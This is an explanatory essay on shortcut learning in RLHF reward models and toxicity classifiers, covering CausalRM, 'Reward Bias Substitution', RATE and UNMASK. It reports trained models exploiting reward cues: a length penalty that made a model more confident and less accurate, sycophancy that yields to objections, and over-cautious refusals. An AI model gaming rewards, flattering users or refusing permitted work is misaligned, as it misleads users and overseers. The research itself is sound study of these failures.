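Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to remove shortcuts without naming them. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from the first part only. A separate predictor is trained to predict the recorded choice from the second part, while the representation is adjusted so that these predictions fail. Another component must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information. A penalty limits how much information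 the first part can hold.

The researchers call the first part causal, but training uses only the recorded choice to determine what belongs there. If length predicts the choice in the training data, the objective favors keeping length in the part that determines the reward and removing it from the other. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but nothing in the objective distinguishes a strong shortcut from a real cause.

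CausalRM still did well against a planted shortcut. The researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones in the training data, then used the phrase equally often for both in the test data. Compared with training on unaltered data, average accuracy on familiar test sets fell by 1.7 points for CausalRM and 11.4 for a standard reward model. CausalRM's objective doesn't explain this success, because the phrase strongly predicted which answer won in the training data.

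Yang and colleagues also used the rewards to train language models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Maths problems make the results easy to check. "Familiar" tests resemble the training data.

| Reward model | Comparisons right, familiar | Comparisons right, new | Problems solved after training, familiar | Problems solved after training, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
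| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM, an earlier correction, limits the information in the representation without splitting it. It scored within two points of the standard reward model on comparisons, but the language model trained on it solved far fewer problems than before training. GoalRM was hardly better than the standard reward model on comparisons, but the language model trained on it did clearly better than the one trained on the standard reward model.

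CausalRM's gain of about six points over the standard reward model is good evidence because it is based on whether the trained model's answers were correct. The results for open-ended conversation depend on the judgement of another language model, which may share some of the reward model's biases. On familiar prompts, this judge rated the CausalRM-trained model's answers better than the standard one's in 54.8% of cases and worse in 12.1%.

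### How one bias can replace another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) explains how a correction can pass its checks and still fail. Developers usually check it on audit data, a fixed set of answers. But the language model they then train on the corrected reward writes different answers, which may combine the cues differently.

The paper's simplest example can be written with three features. Suppose a reward model computes

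r = a · length + b · confidence + w · quality

and only quality matters. A correction subtracts a · length. On the audit data, reliance on length is now exactly zero and reliance on confidence is unchanged, so the correction looks perfect. But assume that the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution, each with a standard deviation of 1. Compared with training on the uncorrected reward, idealised training on the corrected one changes the averages as follows:

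change in confidence = −β · a · ρ

change in quality = −β · a · κ

Here ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and κ is the correlation between length and quality. If longer answers tend to be less confident, removing the reward for length makes the trained model more confident. If longer answers tend to be better, removing that reward also lowers quality.

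The paper classifies corrections by these two kinds of change:

| True quality | No other irrelevant cue changes | Another irrelevant cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The category can also depend on the audit data used to estimate the bias. For example, human annotators and language model judges may favour length to different degrees, which leads to different corrections.

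The paper then proves that audit data alone can't distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. The proof keeps the reward model, correction, audit data and true reward fixed and varies only the starting model. The numbers below illustrate the idea, with β · a = 1:

| Starting model | ρ | κ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
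| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| 3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 4 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

Any score computed from the audit data is the same in all four rows, so the developer can't use it to distinguish the outcomes. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit answer or adds more cues to the benchmark.

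Ranking tests also fail to detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, every comparison has the same result, but the effective optimisation pressure is also halved, so training produces a different language model.

A second theorem states that developers can identify the outcome if they train language models with and without the correction and measure true quality and every irrelevant cue in both sets of answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, developers can only estimate quality and measure the cues they have thought of. The paper recommends testing with at least two starting models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy.

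### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The paper's main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the reward from a widely used reward model, minus a penalty for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments). It used three penalty sizes, with four training runs for each. The researchers then asked the trained models trivia questions and had them state their confidence.

| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
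|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice questions right | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia questions right | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and multiple-choice results stayed the same. But at the larger setting, the model answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and became slightly more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction worked.

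The paper classifies this as harmful substitution, with confidence taking the place of length. However, accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, and the drop in accuracy varied between runs. At the larger penalty, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy is 29% to 52%. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's own preference for confident answers caused the change. They also used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts.

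They then retested two published length corrections on five reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a prompt. One correction fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On general prompts, with all prompts pooled, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and most of the reward models now favoured shorter answers. On maths problems, the same-prompt average rose from 0.076 to 0.096, in favour of longer answers.

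This can happen because pooled and same-prompt correlations differ. Suppose rewards rise by 2 points per 100 words across all prompts, mainly because prompts that need long answers also get higher scores, but by only 0.5 points among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting 2 points per 100 words then penalizes longer answers to the same prompt by 1.5 points per 100 words. The developers could have foreseen this from a causal graph, which would show the prompt as a confounder of length and reward.

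On general prompts, this correction made two reward models choose significantly worse answers and two choose better ones, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2% against the uncorrected versions. One reward model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. It improved answers to general prompts for four reward models, but its win rate for the fifth was 46.2%. Three of the researchers who ran the retest had helped develop this second correction.

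The paper also surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to certify a success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retest just described. Twelve others reported better results from the trained language model but didn't measure the full set of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure the trained model's quality. None measured its confidence.

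### What developers of corrections can reply

Developers can reasonably accept changes in other cues if the answers improve and people can check them. For example, if a language model trained on CausalRM solves more maths problems, a slight change in its tone may not matter. Such changes are harder to justify in open-ended conversation, where true quality is difficult to measure and a side effect such as overconfidence could mislead users.

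The paper's standard for success is also strict. In its exact form, a correction is not a clean success if the average of any untargeted irrelevant cue changes at all, whatever the cause. The paper therefore also gives a version that ignores changes within the margin of error. Still, a correction that lacks the evidence for certification hasn't necessarily failed, and twelve of the surveyed works found improvements after training.

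Developers can also choose better audit data. The impossibility proof assumes that the starting model can vary while the audit data stay the same, which isn't true if the audit data are the starting model's own answers. Those answers show how the cues in them vary together, and a developer could give more weight to the high-reward ones to estimate what training will produce. But strong training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, so the developer might need an enormous sample.

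A fixed penalty per token is a crude correction. Srivastava and colleagues train on differences in quality, and CausalRM doesn't single out length, so the trivia result may not apply to either method. But neither method's training objective prevents substitution, and higher benchmark scores can't show that they avoided it. Researchers could settle the question by repeating the experiment with one of these methods in place of the penalty and measuring the same outcomes.

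### Would a graph have predicted the displacement?

The simple formula for the change in confidence, −β · a · ρ, doesn't contain b, the reward model's weight on confidence. Under the formula's assumptions, confidence would rise even if b were zero, because the starting model's shorter answers are more confident. A developer could therefore forecast displacement before training by sampling the starting model's answers and measuring how each cue varies with length for the same prompt. This requires only correlations, but a causal graph could help the developer decide which cues to measure.

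For the length penalty, such a graph would include the path length ← hedging → confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that language models can write longer, more hedged answers when uncertain, and that reward models favour confident ones. Penalising length should then discourage hedging and raise confidence, which is what happened. However, the paper gives this reasoning alongside the result, so the result wasn't predicted in advance.

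Similar reasoning was less successful for sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This suggests a length penalty should make a model more sycophantic. In the experiment, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers when a user objected without a length penalty, 65% with the smaller penalty and 60% with the larger one, but these changes were not significant. However, endorsing someone's behaviour and giving in to an objection are different kinds of sycophancy, and the starting model already gave in 65% of the time. The paper also cites work in which sycophancy was associated with longer answers, so even the direction of the link is uncertain.

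An earlier test of the same kind of penalty, with different language models and a different reward model, produced over-cautious refusals. Refusals are also short, so a graph that included them would have listed both refusing and overconfidence as possible results of penalising length. To predict which would occur, a developer would have needed measurements from the specific starting model and reward model.

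## How can a causal graph be wrong, and how would its predictions be tested?

A developer can foresee that a length penalty might cause refusals or overconfidence only if the causal graph includes refusing and hedging. Leaving out a variable is one of several mistakes that can make a forecast wrong, and the developer often can't detect them from the training data.

### Mistakes in the graph

Suppose that 60% of the posts in one dialect and 20% of those in another are about policing. Annotators mark 30% of posts about policing and 10% of other posts as harmful, whatever the dialect. They will then mark 22% of the posts in the first dialect and 14% of those in the second as harmful. A developer whose causal graph has no node for topic will attribute this difference to the annotators' reaction to dialect, and will predict that the classifier learns to use dialect, so that rewriting a post into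 the first dialect raises its score. If the classifier has learned to use topic instead, the rewriting will not change the score.

In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende (2024) tried to rule out such explanations by controlling for grammar, word choice and meaning while comparing six toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube, Twitter and interview data. Most of the tools still showed bias against African American English expressions. But dialect shapes grammar and word choice, so holding those fixed also removes part of the effect that a moderator wants to know about.

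An arrow can also point the wrong way. For example, a forum might let people edit their posts after a moderator has flagged them, and many might add a line such as "Edit: why was this flagged?" The word "flagged" will then predict the harmful label. A developer who assumes that the text always comes before the label will expect this cue to work as well on new posts. But new posts don't contain the complaint yet, so a filter that relies on the cue will miss harmful posts as soon as it goes live.

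Kaur and colleagues measured how much a similar mistake lowers accuracy, using photographs of toys in which lighting was linked to the type of toy and camera angle was not. Accuracy under new lighting and angles was 69.6% when both attributes were described correctly. It fell to 65.1% when the researchers deliberately swapped the two descriptions, hardly better than the 64.0% from ordinary training.

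Sometimes the graph is right but the developer can't observe one of its variables. Few datasets record a post's dialect, so researchers use a classifier's guess. Davidson et al. and Zhou et al. both used a model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), which matched the locations of tweets with census data to learn which words went with which population. Davidson et al. caution that people outside a group may also write tweets in language associated with it.

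Random errors in guessing a post's dialect make dialect look less important than it is. In graph A, annotators flag 27% of posts in one dialect and 13.5% in the other. If a classifier puts a random 20% of posts in the wrong dialect, the measured gap shrinks from 13.5 points to 8.1, and dialect drops down the list of predicted cues. Errors that depend on the text can have the opposite effect. If the classifier treats swearing as a sign of the dialect, annotators' dislike of swearing will look like dislike of the dialect. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), three native speakers judged 1,054 texts sampled from those that automatic methods had labeled African American English. Anyone drawing a graph that includes dialect could have native speakers check a few hundred posts in the same way.

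Shortcuts are also hard to predict when two attributes rarely occur apart. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 posts, and almost all those that mix Hindi and English come from a gaming platform. 490 posts have both attributes, 490 have neither, 10 only mix the languages, and 10 only come from the platform. If the posts with both attributes are flagged more often, the developer can't tell whether to predict a shortcut based on language or on gaming talk. With about 30% of posts flagged, a rate estimated from 10 posts has a standard error of 14 points, compared with 3 points if the 1,000 posts were spread evenly over the four combinations. The developer should predict that the classifier will use one cue or both, and collect more of the rare combinations before choosing a repair.

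People can also disagree about whether a correct prediction counts. If a filter relies on swearing, as predicted, that is a shortcut only on a platform that allows profanity. Sabadin and colleagues point out that dialect bias also reflects who labels the data, so different annotators could change which predictions come true. Forecasters therefore have to define harm and describe the annotators beforehand. Otherwise they could later choose a definition that suits the results.

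### Estimating the strength of an arrow

Even a correct graph doesn't show how strongly a word influences the label. The quantity of interest is

effect of a word = average of (label with the word − label without it), with the rest of the text unchanged

Annotators almost never label both versions, so researchers have to estimate the missing label. Wang and Culotta did this by matching each sentence containing a word with the most similar context without it, then comparing the labels. In film reviews, their program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with "it's rare to see a movie that". The first came from a positive review and the second from a negative one, which suggests that "refreshing" matters. When the program matched a context containing "spielberg" with one that had "kevin" in its place, both labels were positive.

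Good matches don't always exist. Wang and Culotta therefore trained a small classifier that used the estimated effects and the quality of the matches to judge whether a word was genuine or spurious. Given one word of each kind, it ranked them correctly 82% of the time for Wikipedia comments and 69% for tweets. It needed a little over a hundred hand-labelled words for each of these datasets.

Adjusting for the entire text instead of looking for matches doesn't work. Gui and Veitch (2022) explain why in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, using the effect of rudeness on how fast people answer an email. Separating rudeness from topic requires rude and polite emails that are otherwise comparable. But the full text of an email determines whether it is rude, so emails with the same text are either all rude or all polite, which violates the overlap condition.

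They solve this by throwing away the part of the text that reflects only the attribute. They train a language model to make two predictions for each email, one as if it were rude and one as if it were polite, and use this pair of numbers in place of the text. Rude and polite emails can have similar pairs, which makes the emails comparable again.

The method assumes that the text contains everything that influences both the attribute and the outcome, and that readers perceive the attribute as the writer intended. Sarcasm would violate the second assumption, as would a dialect that annotators mistake for careless spelling. The estimate also covers only the attribute's direct effect and leaves out anything that rudeness and topic shape jointly, such as an insult that only makes sense in a discussion of football.

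Bansal and Sharma tested three estimators on toxicity data. The direct one trains a classifier, switches the word on and off in each comment, and averages the change in the prediction. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, the estimate includes it. The other two correct the direct estimate by adding the average of

weight × (recorded label − prediction)

The usual weight is 1/p for comments with the word and −1/(1 − p) for those without it, where p is the estimated probability that the word appears, given the rest of the comment. If a cheerful comment contains "kill" when p was only 1%, it gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual comments can determine the result. Bansal and Sharma's estimator learns the weights directly, which avoids dividing by an estimated probability.

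To have a known effect to compare the estimates with, they put an artificial word in front of CivilComments texts and changed the labels so that the word raised the chance of a toxic label by 50 percentage points. The table gives the average error of each estimate with BERT, in percentage points. Lower overlap means that the word appeared less often in the kind of comment where it was unexpected.

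| Overlap | Direct | Weights from probabilities | Weights learned directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 17.4 | 31.4 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |

The learned weights were less reliable with DistilBERT, where the error at 1% overlap was 15.6 points. On real comments, the three methods estimated the effect of "kill" with BERT at 18, 36 and 16 points, and the true effect is unknown. A forecast that depends on the strength of an arrow should therefore have a wide margin of error when the cue is rare in some contexts.

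A good estimate also gave the researchers little control over the filter. In the artificial data, training BERT to match the estimated effect only raised its accuracy on harmless comments containing the word from 3.5% to 4.1%. Worst-group training reached 43% but lowered overall accuracy from 88% to 66%. For "kill", worst-group training got 45% of the harmless comments containing the word right, far more than the matched model, but its overall accuracy was 6.4 points lower.

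### Measuring a cue with imperfect rewrites

Estimates from labelled data measure the effect of a cue on the recorded label, which is one arrow in the causal graph. To test whether a trained classifier relies on the cue, researchers can edit the cue in a text and see whether the classifier's score changes. But a language model asked to make that edit usually changes other things in the text too, so a change in score may not be due to the cue.

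Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this in tests of reward models by rewriting each answer twice. For an answer that has the cue, they compute

effect = R(cue removed, then put back) − R(cue removed)

where R is the reward. Both texts have been through the rewriter, so changes that it always makes should cancel.

In one test, the cue was whether a film review began with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score, and the researchers added typos to the reviews that did. A reward model scored one of these reviews at −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the score was still −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of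 zero. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the cue is present. Dialect could easily break the first assumption. Suppose a rewriter adds odd spellings whenever it turns standard English into African American English and removes them on the way back. If these spellings lower the reward by 0.5 points, the double rewrite's estimate of the effect of dialect will include that drop. Only rewrites by people who speak the dialect would solve this.

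The correction makes a substantial difference for cues that are easier to edit. On several leading reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave much larger estimates of length bias than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One developer had built a reward model to correct the length bias of an earlier model. By RATE's estimates, the new model had improved less than it seemed to and may have begun to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60. RATE doesn't show how a language model trained on the reward will behave.

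### The case for skipping the graph

A developer can look for shortcuts without a causal graph. Counting how often texts with each word or dialect are labeled harmful takes little time, and a language model can suggest likely shortcuts in minutes. The model has probably been trained on papers about identity terms, answer length and refusals, so its list would start with the same shortcuts that researchers have used causal graphs to explain.

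Ravuru and Srivastava compared several ways of finding cues in CivilComments. They used each list to balance the data and retrain BERT's last layer:

| How the cues were found | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No cues (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words most associated with the labels | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Associated words that passed statistical checks | 68.2% | 90.5% |
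| A language model's suggestions, unchecked | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| A language model's suggestions, checked (UNMASK) | 71.8% | 91.0% |

None of these lists came from a causal graph. Even the ten associated words, all of them insults, improved worst-group accuracy on average. The results for both unchecked lists varied a lot between training runs, though, and the ranking of the lists also depended on the repair method. When the researchers instead trained BERT alongside a simple model of the cues, the ten words gave 69.3% and UNMASK's cues 66.0%.

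The same kind of audit works on preference data. In the safety part of RewardBench2, a set of comparisons for testing reward models, UNMASK found that apologetic refusals predicted the recorded choice perfectly. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't check whether any reward model relied on this pattern.

Developers also can't count on software to supply a causal graph. In the tabular prediction tasks of Nastl and Hardt, algorithms that look for causes in data either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better than the researchers' own selection. Nastl and Hardt's main result, that models using every feature beat models using only causes, is an argument for skipping the graph. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the causal features changed their relationship to the outcome between domains, while the relationships of some other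 features stayed stable. On this view, the experiments showed that the assumptions of causal methods didn't hold in those data. This is a fair defence of the theory, but of little help to a developer who can't tell in advance which relationships will be stable.

### What an audit leaves open

After finding a cue, a developer has to choose a repair. As the example of graphs A and B showed, a table of label rates isn't enough to choose between relabelling and reweighting.

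Ranking cues by label rate can also put them in the wrong order. In Bansal and Sharma's sample, 66% of comments containing "gay" had a toxic label, which placed it fifth of eight words, behind "racist", "black", "hate" and "white". It ranked first by estimated effect on the label, at 22 points, while "hate" had an estimated effect of 6 points. The true effects are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them, but an audit based on rates alone would have given "gay" less attention than it probably deserves.

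The source of an association also affects which changes will cause errors. If a slang word predicts harm because a keyword search selected the training posts, the link should weaken once the filter receives every post on the platform, but not when new annotators who know the slang label the same posts. If the word predicts harm because the old annotators disliked it, the link should weaken with the new annotators but not with the wider set of posts.

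Developers can sometimes get this information without a causal graph, although defenders of causal graphs sometimes argue otherwise. A developer with labelled posts from a new platform can test every repair on them and keep the best one. Someone who remembers how the data were collected may also reach the right answer without a graph. A graph is most useful when there are no data from the new setting yet, as is often the case before a launch.

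### A fair test

To compare the approaches, researchers would have to collect the forecasts before anyone trained a classifier:

1. Choose a dataset whose shortcuts no one has published, so that neither people nor language models can copy the answers from earlier papers.
2. Give one team the record of how the data were sampled, written and labelled. It draws a graph and writes down a ranked list of cues, the direction of each effect, some cues that it expects the models to ignore, and the best repair for each shortcut. The team may measure how common a cue is and how easily a pretrained model detects it.
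3. Give a second team the labelled data for a plain audit, and ask a language model for a list based on the same record and some sample texts. Everyone deposits their lists with a date.
4. Train at least two kinds of pretrained model, several times each, because BERT and RoBERTa used different cues from the same data.
5. Edit every cue on any of the lists. The editors shouldn't know which list a cue came from. They should add it to some texts and remove it from others, since Reber and colleagues found that these effects can differ considerably.
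6. Count a cue as used if the edits move the score by more than a threshold set in advance, then score the lists.

Suppose the models use 10 cues in all. The team with the graph names 8 cues, and the models use 6 of them. The audit lists 20, and the models use 9 of those.

| Forecast | Cues named | Cues used | Share of named cues that were used | Share of used cues that were named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
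| Graph | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Audit | 20 | 9 | 45% | 90% |

The F1 score, which combines the last two columns, is 67% for the graph and 60% for the audit. But if one of the graph's six successful predictions had failed, with the total still at 10, its score would have been 56%, below the audit's. One dataset is too little to show which method predicts better. If the cues were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 6 successes out of 8 would run from 35% to 97%.

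A developer may also care more about missed shortcuts than about false leads. The audit requires 12 more editing tests than the graph and finds 3 more shortcuts, or one for every 4 extra tests. When tests are as cheap as RATE's, the extra shortcuts are worth the extra tests, and most developers would prefer the audit in this example. If every cue the classifier uses was on at least one of these two lists, 5 were on both and the graph found only 1 that the audit missed.

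A fair test should therefore also score the advice about repairs and shifts, where graphs ought to have an advantage. For each of the 6 shortcuts, the graph team could predict whether relabelling or reweighting would reduce the model's reliance more. Someone guessing would get at least 5 of the 6 right about 11% of the time, so this test would also need several datasets. The audit team should be allowed to guess too, or to run small trials that take as much effort as drawing the graph.

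A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that had registered such predictions before training, though one search could have missed some. The closest match is UNMASK. Ravuru and Srivastava drew its cue lists from the data alone, but they published the lists and the test results together. By the scoring above, BERT used 90% of the cues on the MNLI list and RoBERTa used 60%. The researchers tested only the cues on their own list, so no one can calculate what share of all the shortcuts UNMASK found.
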